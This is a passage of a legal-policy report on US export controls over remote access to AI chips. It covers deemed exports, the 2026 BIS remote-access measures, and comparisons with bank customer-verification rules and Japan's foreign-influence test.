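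Authorised signers, the people who can sign a company's cheques or approve its payments, are the nearest banking equivalent of employees with cloud logins. A large company may have dozens of them. In 2002, US regulators proposed that banks verify every signer, but dropped the idea after banks objected that it would be too burdensome. Under the final rule, a bank looks at signers when it cannot verify the company by other means. BIS used a very similar provision in its proposal, which is where the proposal's reference to "signatories" comes from.

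Bank law is stricter about some accounts that one bank holds at another. In a payable-through account, a foreign bank lets its own customers make payments directly through its account at a US bank. If the foreign bank is in a high-risk category, for instance because it operates under an offshore licence, the US bank must obtain information about anyone authorised to direct transactions through the account and ask whose money is in it. The Treasury can impose a similar duty when it finds that a country or foreign bank is a serious money-laundering concern.

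University staff who use the university's account resemble authorised signers, because they act for their employer. The Beijing professor is more like the customer of a foreign bank, since he uses somebody else's account for his own purposes. A university account with many outside guests therefore most closely resembles a payable-through account.

The comparison doesn't imply that cloud providers should identify every guest. The strict duty applies only to foreign banks that regulators consider risky, and a US university is not an obvious equivalent. The US bank also relies on the foreign bank for the names, and in most countries the law requires banks to know their customers. A university has no comparable duty to know who its guest users are, so a provider that asked for their identities might get incomplete answers.

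Voci rejected the comparison with banks altogether, because banking has international standards for identity checks and the cloud industry has none. The difference seriously weakens the analogy, because a customer who refuses to answer an American bank's questions will face similar ones at most foreign banks, while a cloud customer may find a foreign provider that asks for little more than payment.

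American regulators still tend to require identification only of direct customers, even in new markets. In 2026, five federal agencies proposed identification rules for companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value (Notabene, *Response to the Joint Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). The Blockchain Association, a trade group, welcomed the agencies' decision to cover people who deal directly with the issuer and leave out those who trade the tokens later.

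### Screening remote users of chips sold to China

Under BIS's January 2026 rule on exports of the H200 and similar chips to China and Macau, an exporter that wants case-by-case review of its application must show how the recipient will keep certain parties from using the chips remotely. These include military and military-intelligence users and companies on the Entity List. The recipient does the screening, and the exporter describes the recipient's procedures to BIS.

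The exporter must also submit a list of intended remote end users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. If the recipient rents out the chips, it must not pass models trained on those chips to end users who were not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define "remote end user". The term could mean the company that rents the chips or each engineer who works on them. The first reading seems more likely, because a Chinese cloud company can name the businesses it expects to serve but can hardly know in advance which of their employees will log in. BIS also estimated that an application takes about half an hour, which leaves little time for listing staff.

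Even on the stricter reading, the condition would not affect any of the four cases, because it applies only to chips exported to China or Macau. BIS addressed foreign data centers separately in November 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins.

### Letting providers report suspected misuse

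A provider that suspects that a customer is a front may not be allowed to tell the government. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from giving customers' records to government agencies without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA and SIIA argued that the training reports in the 2024 proposal would have broken this law. One exception covers customers who consent, and BIS could perhaps have told providers to write consent into their contracts. But SIIA thought none of the exceptions applied.

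The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on June 26, 2026, would remove part of this obstacle. It would let providers report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to a press release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). In the release, Moolenaar said that the bill would also require cloud companies to verify "the identity of their users", but the release's summary of the bill mentions only the permission to report.

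Permission to report would be most useful in case D. Suppose a customer claiming to be a Delaware start-up rents 512 chips, and its payments come from an unfamiliar company in Hong Kong. The provider could report this without waiting for a subpoena, and investigators could look into who was behind the company. In cases A to C the provider would usually have nothing suspicious to report, because the customer is who it claims to be.

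## What is a deemed export, and who carries the duty?

A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A company may therefore need an export licence to show a design to an employee who is a foreign person. The rule applies to individual employees, students and guests, whereas customer verification covers only the party that signs the contract. But the rule concerns what these people learn, and the duty falls on whoever gives them the information, usually their employer or university.

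### How the rule works

The main definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out what the EAR covers. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or a repair manual. Source code is a program in the form that programmers write and read. The rule leaves out object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. An employer can therefore give a foreign employee a compiled program without making a deemed export, but may need a licence to show her its source code.

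Controlled technology is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. A factory tour, a phone call or a shared folder can each involve a release. Looking at the outside of a machine normally doesn't, because it reveals nothing controlled. Anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission they would need to hand over the technology itself.

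A deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. A release to him counts as an export to the UK, even while he is working in the United States. If he gets a US green card, the rule no longer applies to him. When someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. The State Department's separate rules on military technology are stricter and count every country where a person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

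A person's employer can matter too. In another of the FAQs, an Indian on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List joins a training programme at a US firm. BIS treats a release to him as a release to the organisation, because he still works there, so the US firm needs a licence even for technology it could send to India without one. BIS wrote this answer before 2013, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the professor in case C if his university is on the list, as Beihang University in Beijing is.

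In all other cases, the releasing party needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's country. Much commercial technology can go almost anywhere without a licence, so employers never need one for most foreign employees.

A parallel rule covers releases abroad. If a French company that lawfully received a controlled American design shows it to a Chinese employee in Paris, the company makes a "deemed reexport" to China. Showing the design to a French employee is not a reexport.

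One alternative to a licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives foreign employers is to screen regular employees for "substantive contacts" with countries in Group D:5, such as China. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, or a residence, salary or business relationships there. BIS states that nationality alone does not bar an employee from access, but BIS presumes that someone with substantive contacts poses a risk of diversion. According to BIS's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*, this approach began as guidance in 2013 and entered the regulations in 2016.

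The definition of contacts is so broad that many Chinese citizens would meet it just by keeping in touch with people at home. Even so, a company in Paris can sometimes clear an employee by looking at her actual ties. The regulations do not give her employer that option if she works in Texas.

### An engineer and a chip design

Suppose a company in Texas makes analog-to-digital converters, chips that turn radio signals into digital data. Phone networks and military radars both use them. The company's fastest model is on the US control list under entry 3A001. The company has hired a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa and wants her to improve the chip, so she needs the design file.

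The company first classifies the file. The design is unpublished, and entry 3E001 covers technology for developing and producing such chips. The company then checks the engineer's status. She has no green card, and her most recent citizenship is Chinese. Finally, the company checks whether it would need a licence to email the file to China. It would, and none of the usual exceptions covers China, so the company must get a licence before she opens the file. A Canadian engineer could open it without a licence, because this control does not extend to Canada.

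The application looks much like one for a shipment of goods. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the company lists the engineer as the "ultimate consignee", where an exporter would normally name the foreign recipient. It must enter a dollar value but can put $1. It attaches her passport, visa and work permit, a letter describing the technology and her job, and a résumé that covers any military service and explains any gaps in employment. Each application can cover only one person.

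The company can employ her on other projects while it waits, since the EAR do not regulate hiring. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the licence conditions. The engineer must promise in writing not to pass on the technology without permission. Each year the company reports whether her job or immigration status has changed. The approval lasts only while her visa and work permit are valid, and the company no longer needs it if she becomes a permanent resident.

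### The duty falls on the party that releases the technology

In this example, the manufacturer that sold the company its computers has no duty to find out about the engineer, because it has released nothing to her. The same is true of a cloud provider if the company only stores the design file in its account and gives the engineer a login. The company decided to show her the file, and it is the party that knows what the file contains and which passport she holds.

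A supplier does take on the duty if its own staff release controlled information. For example, if a technician from the manufacturer of the company's test equipment teaches the engineer how to rebuild the equipment, the manufacturer is releasing its technology to a foreign person and may need its own licence. The engineer can also take on the duty, for instance by showing the design to a Chinese friend at another company.

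Individuals can go to prison for breaching this duty. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, partly for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student use restricted data from a US Air Force drone project. He was sentenced to four years in prison. The case fell under the State Department's rules on military technology, but those rules also place the duty on the person who shares the information.

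### What employers and universities do in practice

Many employers first learn of the rule when they sponsor a worker's visa. Since 2011, a company petitioning for an H-1B worker has had to certify on the immigration form whether it needs an export licence to release technology to that person. If so, it must also promise to withhold the technology until it has the licence. The same requirements apply to certain transfers within multinational companies and to visas for people of "extraordinary ability" in science or business.

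Students and most exchange visitors come on visas that do not use this form, so a university can host a visiting scholar without making the certification. A guest who logs in from Beijing needs no visa. The university still has a duty not to release controlled technology, but in these cases no routine immigration paperwork mentions it.

An organisation that applies for a licence must also submit a technology control plan. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The chip company's plan might include a locked laboratory, a restricted folder and a list of people allowed to open it. The plan mainly protects against accidental releases to colleagues whom the licence does not cover.

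The number of licences has been small. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) counted about 846 deemed-export applications in fiscal year 2003, or 7% of all export applications that BIS processed. The number had risen to 1,056 by fiscal year 2007, according to *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel that advised the Commerce Department. The law let companies bring in up to 85,000 new H-1B workers that year, though most of them presumably never touched technology that needed a licence.

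BIS approved between 84% and 92% of the applications each year from 2002 to 2007. It returned nearly all the others without a decision, often because they were incomplete or unnecessary, and never rejected more than nine in a year. Three companies submitted 54% of recent applications. The committee concluded that many organisations either did not know about the rule or had found ways to work outside it.

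Enforcement was even rarer. The committee cited a 2006 counterintelligence report that found only one deemed-export violation had ever gone to trial, partly because such violations are hard to prove. Later cases have mostly ended in settlements. In 2014 the equipment maker Intevac agreed to pay $115,000 to settle allegations that it had given a Russian employee in California access to controlled design information and left that access in place while its licence application was pending.

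The inspector general found that BIS did not inspect licence holders to see whether they kept to the conditions of their licences, because it lacked the resources. BIS now has compliance staff who review the annual reports, but the employer writes those reports, and a company that never applies for a licence does not have to write any.

### Published information and fundamental research

Most university research falls outside the rule. The EAR do not cover information that is already public, such as journal articles and most freely available software, or material taught in ordinary catalogue courses. They also exclude technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

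Under the EAR, fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on the work for commercial or national-security reasons. A sponsor may review a draft to remove its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. If the researchers agree to keep results secret, those results lose the fundamental research exclusion.

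The exclusion covers a project's results, but not everything used to produce them. Suppose an American professor and the Beijing professor in case C are developing a new training method together. They can share their code and results freely if they intend to publish them. But if a chip company has lent the American a confidential design manual, he cannot assume he may show it to his colleague. The exclusion also does not cover exports of equipment, so it would not allow him to ship the chips to Beijing.

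The policy behind the exclusion comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed on September 21, 1985, when American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting useful technology from universities. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defined fundamental research in nearly the same words as today's regulations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* reported that the government would mainly use classification when it needed to keep such research secret. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the national security adviser confirmed that the directive remained in effect (Rice (2001), in *Condoleeza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*).

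The directive barred other restrictions on unclassified, federally funded research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". In the Federal Register (2006), BIS argued that export-control laws are such statutes, so it could require a licence when a foreign researcher received controlled technology during a project, even if the results were free to publish. Universities had complained that this contradicted the directive. BIS's reading fits the text, but it means that a laboratory doing entirely open research must still know whether any of its equipment comes with controlled information.

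### The dispute over birthplace and equipment

The inspector general's 2004 report proposed two changes that would have greatly broadened the rule. The first would have required a licence for anyone born in a country to which exports of the technology were controlled, even if they had since become citizens of another country. The inspector general worried that someone from a country of concern could get a new passport and then see controlled technology without scrutiny.

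According to Physics Today's *Proposed export restrictions withdrawn*, tens of thousands of people born in China had become Canadian citizens and faced few restrictions in American laboratories. The proposal would have required their employers to treat them as Chinese.

The second change concerned equipment. The EAR restrict technology for the "use" of many items, and define use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Some BIS officials thought that information counted as use technology only if it covered all six activities. The inspector general objected that hardly anyone does all six, and wanted to replace "and" with "or". With that change, a laboratory might have needed a licence just to teach a foreign student how to operate a controlled machine.

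The inspector general's staff had found such a machine at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department research agency. The computer-controlled machine tool, which could make missile parts among other things, was in a laboratory that hosted about 45 foreign guest researchers at any time. It was unclear which of them could use the machine or read its manual.

BIS asked for public comments in 2005 and received 311, including submissions from 88 academic institutions. Almost everyone who commented on birthplace opposed the change. They argued that it was unfair and might break anti-discrimination and privacy laws, and that the inspector general had not shown any benefit to security. Universities feared that the new definition for equipment would require thousands of licences for routine laboratory work. Some companies thought it would change little, because they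 already read "and" as "or".

BIS withdrew both proposals in May 2006. It reasoned that a new citizenship or permanent residency is better evidence of allegiance than a birthplace because people choose it. It also decided that all six activities must be present, although its senior officials had earlier told the inspector general's staff that they agreed to "and/or". BIS explained that the control on use technology dates from the Cold War, when Western governments feared that Eastern bloc countries would copy their machines. Someone who knows how to perform all six activities could probably copy or improve a machine, but someone who can only operate it could not.

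That argument makes sense for a machine tool whose design is the secret, but it is less persuasive for AI chips, where the worry is what a person can produce with them.

BIS left the broader questions to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee. Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, chaired it, and its members included university leaders and a former deputy director of the CIA. In December 2007 the committee recommended replacing the whole licensing process.

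The committee called the existing criteria for judging a foreigner's loyalty "superficial". It compared two British citizens born in Iran, one who moved to Britain shortly after birth and one who grew up in Iran and became British only recently. BIS would treat them the same. The committee wanted the government to consider country of birth, all previous countries of residence, current citizenship, and the person's past and present activities. It agreed with the inspector general that birthplace was relevant but disagreed that it should be decisive.

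The committee also pointed out that most of the export violations it knew of involved US citizens, to whom the deemed-export rule does not apply. It saw a weakness in BIS's newly confirmed definition of "use" as well, because two people working together could each learn three of the six activities and so acquire all six without a licence.

The advisory committee on deemed exports recommended protecting far fewer technologies much more strictly. Under its proposal, companies and universities with good compliance records could become "trusted entities" and move staff and information within their own organisations without individual licences. In February 2008, twelve business organisations questioned whether the recommendations were practical, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008).

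BIS never made the committee's central recommendation on loyalty the general rule, and still goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The test is crude, but an employer can apply it by looking at a passport. The committee wanted the government to judge an engineer's "probable loyalties" because an employer would struggle to do so.

### Japan's influence test

Japan's test is whether the recipient is under foreign influence. Its trade law has long required a resident of Japan to get a licence before giving controlled technology to a non-resident, even inside the country. *Expanding application of deemed export*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that people without a home in Japan are more likely to leave and take the knowledge with them. But a foreigner normally becomes a resident on starting a job in Japan or after six months there, so a university could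 share controlled technology with a foreign researcher on its staff without a licence, however close her ties to a foreign government.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) closed this gap with a change that took effect on May 1, 2022. A resident under strong foreign influence now counts as a non-resident for this purpose. Previously, a licence was needed only when that resident passed the technology on to a non-resident. Now the organisation that gives the resident the technology also needs one, as Tokyo Metropolitan University's *About the Specific Category Approach* (2022) explains.

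METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance with the Regulations of Deemed Export* (2021), a handout for new university staff, describes three kinds of influence:

- **Contract:** the person works for, or is otherwise under the contractual control of, a foreign government, company or university. One example is a professor in Japan who also has a job at a foreign university.
- **Money:** a foreign government has substantial control over the person through financial support, such as a scholarship or a large personal grant from a state recruitment programme. METI's detailed rules set the threshold at 25% of the person's annual income.
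- **Instructions:** the person is acting in Japan on the orders or at the request of a foreign government.

New staff who might have access to controlled technology, including Japanese citizens, must confirm whether any of the specific categories applies to them. Kyushu University's *Confirmation Letter on the Applicability of the Specific Categories* (2022) is one example. If someone falls into a category, the university must apply for the licence, so the duty rests with the releasing organisation, as in the United States. METI adds that falling into a category does not in itself make someone a security concern.

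Japan's test would make the most difference in case A. If the American employer gave its Chinese engineer a controlled chip design, it would need a licence under the US rule because of her nationality. Under Japan's test, it would not need one unless she had, for example, a scholarship from the Chinese government or a contract with a Chinese company. The professor in case C would still be covered, because he works for a foreign university.

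In cases B and D, the two tests would usually give the same result, because sending a design to a contractor in China, or to the Chinese firm behind a front company, is an ordinary export. In case D, the front company would have to apply for the licence, but it has a strong incentive not to.

Japan's test can also apply to a country's own citizens. Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard, had a contract with a Chinese university that promised him up to $50,000 a month. He was a US citizen, so giving him controlled technology in the United States was never a deemed export. In Japan, a professor with the same contract would fall into the first category, but the university would depend largely on the professor to disclose it. In 2021 a jury convicted Lieber of lying to federal investigators about his ties to China.

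## Is running a workload on a controlled chip a deemed export?

Running a workload on a controlled chip is generally not a deemed export. A deemed export happens when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and a user who runs a job on a rented chip normally receives neither. They send in a program and data and get back a result, such as a trained model. The result doesn't include information about how Nvidia designed or made the chip.

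The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has taken broadly this view since 2009, in three letters to companies that asked about cloud computing. Until November 2026, the computing itself generally needed no licence, whatever the user's nationality. Users and providers could still break export law in other ways, for instance by sharing controlled source code or knowingly helping a foreign military-intelligence agency.

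### Using a machine and learning how it works

Under the EAR, an AI chip is a commodity, like a machine tool or a pump, so the deemed-export rule does not cover it. A US company can hand a controlled chip to a Chinese engineer in its Texas office without making a deemed export. It would need a licence if it knew she was going to take the chip to China.

Running a job requires some knowledge of how to operate the chip, but it is hard to argue that this knowledge is controlled "use" technology. To meet that definition, information must cover all six activities that BIS lists under "use", which include operation, installation, overhaul and refurbishing. A renter learns how to submit a job but never sees the provider's technicians install the servers or replace broken ones.

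If a control list entry names only some of the six activities, information about those activities alone is enough to fall under it. BIS could therefore write an entry for technology to operate AI chips. Even then, most of what a renter needs to know is in public manuals, and the EAR do not cover published information.

Older guidance, BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, adds a second test, under which the control covers only information "peculiarly responsible" for a machine's controlled performance. Information that would not help an operator copy or improve the machine probably falls into EAR99, unless the machine's operation directly relates to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. EAR99 is the residual category of items that mostly need no licence.

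In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the technology for them. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) state that the main control, imposed for reasons of "regional stability", does not apply to deemed exports. A separate anti-terrorism control did apply, so companies needed a licence to release the technology to people from Iran, North Korea or Syria. The regional stability control did not require an American chip company to get a licence before showing a Chinese employee the design of an AI chip, though older controls on chip technology might still require one.

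In October 2023, BIS reorganised the chip controls and extended them to more countries (BIS, 2023). It gave separate labels to items elsewhere on the control list that matched the restricted chips in performance. It seems to have kept the exclusion for deemed exports.

### The three advisory opinions

An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS tells one company how the rules apply to the facts that the company described.

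In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether the EAR covered renting out computing power for storing data and running programs, and whether it had to ask about customers' nationality. Customers reached the machines over the internet, mostly with open-source software, and the provider could not see what they ran. BIS (2009) answered no to both questions, reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR can still apply to any non-public software, manuals or advice that the provider sends to customers.

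BIS then considered who the exporter is when a user takes results abroad. Under the EAR, the exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to decide whether an item leaves the country. A foreign user gets the main benefit from downloading the results, but cannot be the exporter because he is not in the United States. BIS said the provider isn't the exporter either, unless it acts as the user's agent. By this reasoning, there may be nobody to apply for a licence, even if the results are controlled technology.

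The answer is different when an American customer stores its own controlled data in the cloud. In an example from Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011), a US company stores such data with a US provider, and someone in India then downloads it. The law firm expected the government to hold the US company responsible.

The 2009 opinion also addressed a rule that did restrict remote use by nationality. Under License Exception APP, companies could export certain powerful computers without a licence, but nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not access them "either physically or computationally". BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which work moves among many machines and nobody can tell which one a given person is using. That reasoning would be weaker for the 512-chip job described earlier, because a provider normally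 reserves particular machines for such a job.

In the second opinion, from January 2011, BIS answered a cloud company that had asked whether it needed deemed-export licences for foreign IT administrators who might see customers' controlled technology while maintaining its systems. BIS said it did not, reasoning that a company that isn't an exporter can't make a deemed export, even when its administrators look at customers' data.

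Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that a person who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed". This seems right, since a factory owner who shows a foreign visitor a controlled blueprint makes a deemed export without sending anything abroad.

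Villasenor (2011), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, pointed out that if a controlled design has reached a foreign administrator and the provider did not release it, only the customer could have released it. The customer could in theory ask about the nationality of all the provider's technicians, but service contracts rarely dealt with this.

*What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes an exclusion that BIS introduced in 2016. Sending or storing unclassified technology with end-to-end encryption is not an export if it meets certain conditions, such as not deliberately storing the data in a D:5 country. An export happens only when someone gives a foreign person the means to read the data. The exclusion helps customers more with storage than with training, because chips normally have to work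 on decrypted data.

The third opinion concerned online stores whose foreign customers use a program on a US server without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS concluded that this is not an export of software, even if the customer is a foreign government and the program contains encryption that the store could not send to that government without a licence. BIS added that there might still be an export of technology.

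Latham & Watkins notes that the three opinions are specific to their facts and mostly concern providers. None of the companies had asked about training AI models. The software trade group BSA urged BIS to reaffirm the opinions to provide legal certainty, which suggests that its members were not sure BIS would stand by them. The principle survived until November 2026, when BIS's remote-access rule narrowed but did not entirely overturn it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

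### What could still need a licence

Suppose the engineer in case A needs to modify her company's training software to run a job. If the company would need a licence to send the source code to China, it also needs one to show her the code. Common AI training software is public, so this requirement would mostly affect specialised code, such as software for designing certain advanced chips.

The results can also be controlled. If the job produces a design for a restricted radar component, that design counts as technology, and the company may need a licence to give it to a foreign person even though running the job did not require one.

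Another part of the EAR requires US persons to get a licence before providing a service that they know will assist certain weapons work, even if the EAR don't otherwise cover the service. In the 2009 opinion, BIS applied this requirement to cloud providers whose customers were developing missiles or chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will assist such work, but BIS did not require providers to ask about users' nationality. For missiles, the requirement depended on which country the work was done in or for.

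As in BIS's proposed cloud rule, US persons here include anyone in the United States. The restriction therefore applies to the engineer in case A, even though she is a foreign person under the deemed-export rule. It also applies to an American citizen working from Shanghai.

BIS (2025) applied these restrictions to AI in a policy statement of May 13, 2025. It warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in D:5 countries and Macau. A licence might be necessary for:

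- supplying chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a party headquartered in one of these places;
- putting chips that a provider already has to such a use;
- supporting or working on such training as a US person.

BIS's introduction to the list limits it to people who know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Renting chips to a Chinese retailer to train a shopping assistant therefore still needed no licence, even though the last item, read alone, seems to cover any model that an American helps to train for any Chinese company.

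WilmerHale wrote in *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) that the statement still raised the legal risk. It was not a regulation, but it gave companies "knowledge" of the danger, which could trigger licence requirements. BIS also told companies not to blind themselves to warning signs. It warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule. A provider that cannot see what its customers train will still rarely have the necessary knowledge, unless it can infer this from a customer's identity.

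### The control on model weights

In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on chip exports and required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. BIS's policy was to refuse most applications, with exceptions for certain companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. BIS argued that people can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so a single leak could be permanent. The rule did not restrict the use of finished models through apps or programming interfaces.

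BIS put weights in the technology section of its control list, under entry 4E091, so the deemed-export rule could apply to them. An AI company might have needed a licence before letting a foreign researcher open the weights file. But WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the allied countries. The Chinese engineer in case A could therefore have worked on her company's most valuable model without a licence. A student or guest researcher probably could not have used the exemption. It would not have covered the contractor in case B either, because sending weights to China is an ordinary export.

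Very few jobs would have been large enough to reach the threshold. Doing so in three weeks would have taken roughly 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips instead of 512. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* adds that the control did not cover an unpublished model if training it took less computing than training an equivalent of the best model with published weights. So the threshold would have risen as published models improved.

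According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the rule also addressed training a model for a foreign entity's US subsidiary and handing over the weights, which is close to case D.

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half, so companies were still legally required to comply. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

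### The four cases before November 2026

Assume that the 512-chip job ran in a US data center and that nobody involved knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

| Case | Did the computing need a licence? | What else might have needed one? |
|---|---|---|
| A: Chinese engineer at a US company in the US | No | Showing her controlled technology or source code |
| B: Contractor in China for a US company | No | Sending him controlled technology or software, including compiled programs |
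| C: Beijing professor with a US university login | No | Giving him controlled technology, or almost any unpublished technology if his university is on the Entity List |
| D: US front company for a Chinese firm | No | Sending controlled technology, software or results to the firm |

In case B, the company could avoid some of these problems by keeping its software on a US server. Under the 2014 opinion, the contractor's use of a program there would not be an export as long as he didn't download it. If he downloaded a trained model to his laptop in China, that could be an export, and his American client would probably be responsible because he was working on its behalf. But most models needed no licence, because no control on weights was being enforced.

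Case C shows a limit of the Entity List, which covered goods, software and technology but not computing power. A listed Chinese university could therefore use American chips over the internet unless other rules, such as Treasury sanctions, forbade it. In 2023, Heim and Egan recommended closing this gap by stopping US providers from supplying large amounts of computing power to listed organisations.

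The Chinese firm in case D faced much stricter rules for owning chips than for renting them, because the headquarters test has applied to chip exports since November 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips that nobody could send it without a licence. The firm would have needed a front mainly to get around a provider's own policies or to hide a military purpose. If that purpose was military intelligence, a front that knew about it broke the law by helping, but an unsuspecting provider did not.

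### Would "deemed access" make sense?

BIS or Congress could extend the idea of a deemed export to computing, so that letting a foreign person use a controlled chip would count as exporting the chip to that person's country. This could be called "deemed access", although the law does not use that term.

The definition of remote access in the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, comes closest to treating the use of a chip as a deemed export. As Latham & Watkins describe it, the term covers access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item in another location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. In case A, the engineer's access from her desk in Texas could meet this definition if the chips were in Oregon. But the bill would only let BIS require licences, and BIS would still have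 to decide who needs one.

Supporters of the bill argue that renting a chip gives a user the benefit of owning it. Representative John Moolenaar said the bill would make cloud computing subject to export control "just like physical chips". Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* had already made the same point about cloud software, which a foreign customer uses exactly as if he had installed it on his own computer. The argument is fairly strong for AI, because a Chinese company that trains a model on 2,000 rented chips ends up with the same weights as it would if it owned them.

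Heim and Egan emphasise that renting a chip gives a customer less than owning one. An exported chip stays in China, where its owner can combine it with others and use it for anything, whereas a renter gets computing power only at a given moment, and the provider can measure the renter's use and cut it off.

Being able to cut off a customer is an advantage, but it doesn't recover a model that the customer has already downloaded. BIS argued for controlling weights because nobody can recall them. The provider would have to notice a problem during the three weeks of the training job. Cutting off access is more useful against a customer who needs chips every day to run a model for millions of people.

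The supporters' argument that renting resembles owning, even if correct, doesn't show that the rule should depend on each user's nationality. The deemed-export rule makes sense because people remember what they learn. For the same reason, BIS's 2023 guidance on the chip rule let foreign employees keep using technology they had lawfully received before the new controls. Computing power is different, because an engineer who used 512 chips last month no longer has them. A licence for deemed access would therefore have to cover a set amount of computing over a set period, and somebody would have to track each person's use.

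The benefit also usually goes to someone other than the user. In case A, the American company owns the trained model. The engineer could steal the weights, but so could a colleague who is a US citizen. Her employer could give her the chip without a licence, so it would be hard to justify requiring one before she ran a job on it. Without a minimum size, the rule would also apply to a foreign student doing homework on a single chip.

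A headquarters test fits case D better than case C, because it depends on which company will own the model, and in case C there may be no such company. The professor runs the job for his own research and can take the model back to Beijing, but under a rule aimed at the account holder, the government would see only an American university. It would learn more about where the model is going from his employer and location than from his passport, because a Chinese citizen on the American university's own faculty could run the same job for an entirely American project.

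## How far do the 2026 remote-access measures look past the account holder?

Two US measures addressed remote access in 2026. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since November 19, extends beyond the account holder to the company that gets the computing power, but apparently not to the person who runs the job. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate individual users too. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. Even if it becomes law, it will restrict nobody until BIS writes regulations under it.

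### Chips for Chinese companies outside China

The November rule extends the headquarters test. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence under this test to supply advanced chips even to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the EAR in January 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

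BIS settled the question in guidance dated May 31, 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that the requirement had never lapsed, and it advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners.

The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting compute. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could import chips and rent them all to ByteDance, because the headquarters test applied to the company that received the hardware. BIS also told genuine data-center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

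### What has needed a licence since November

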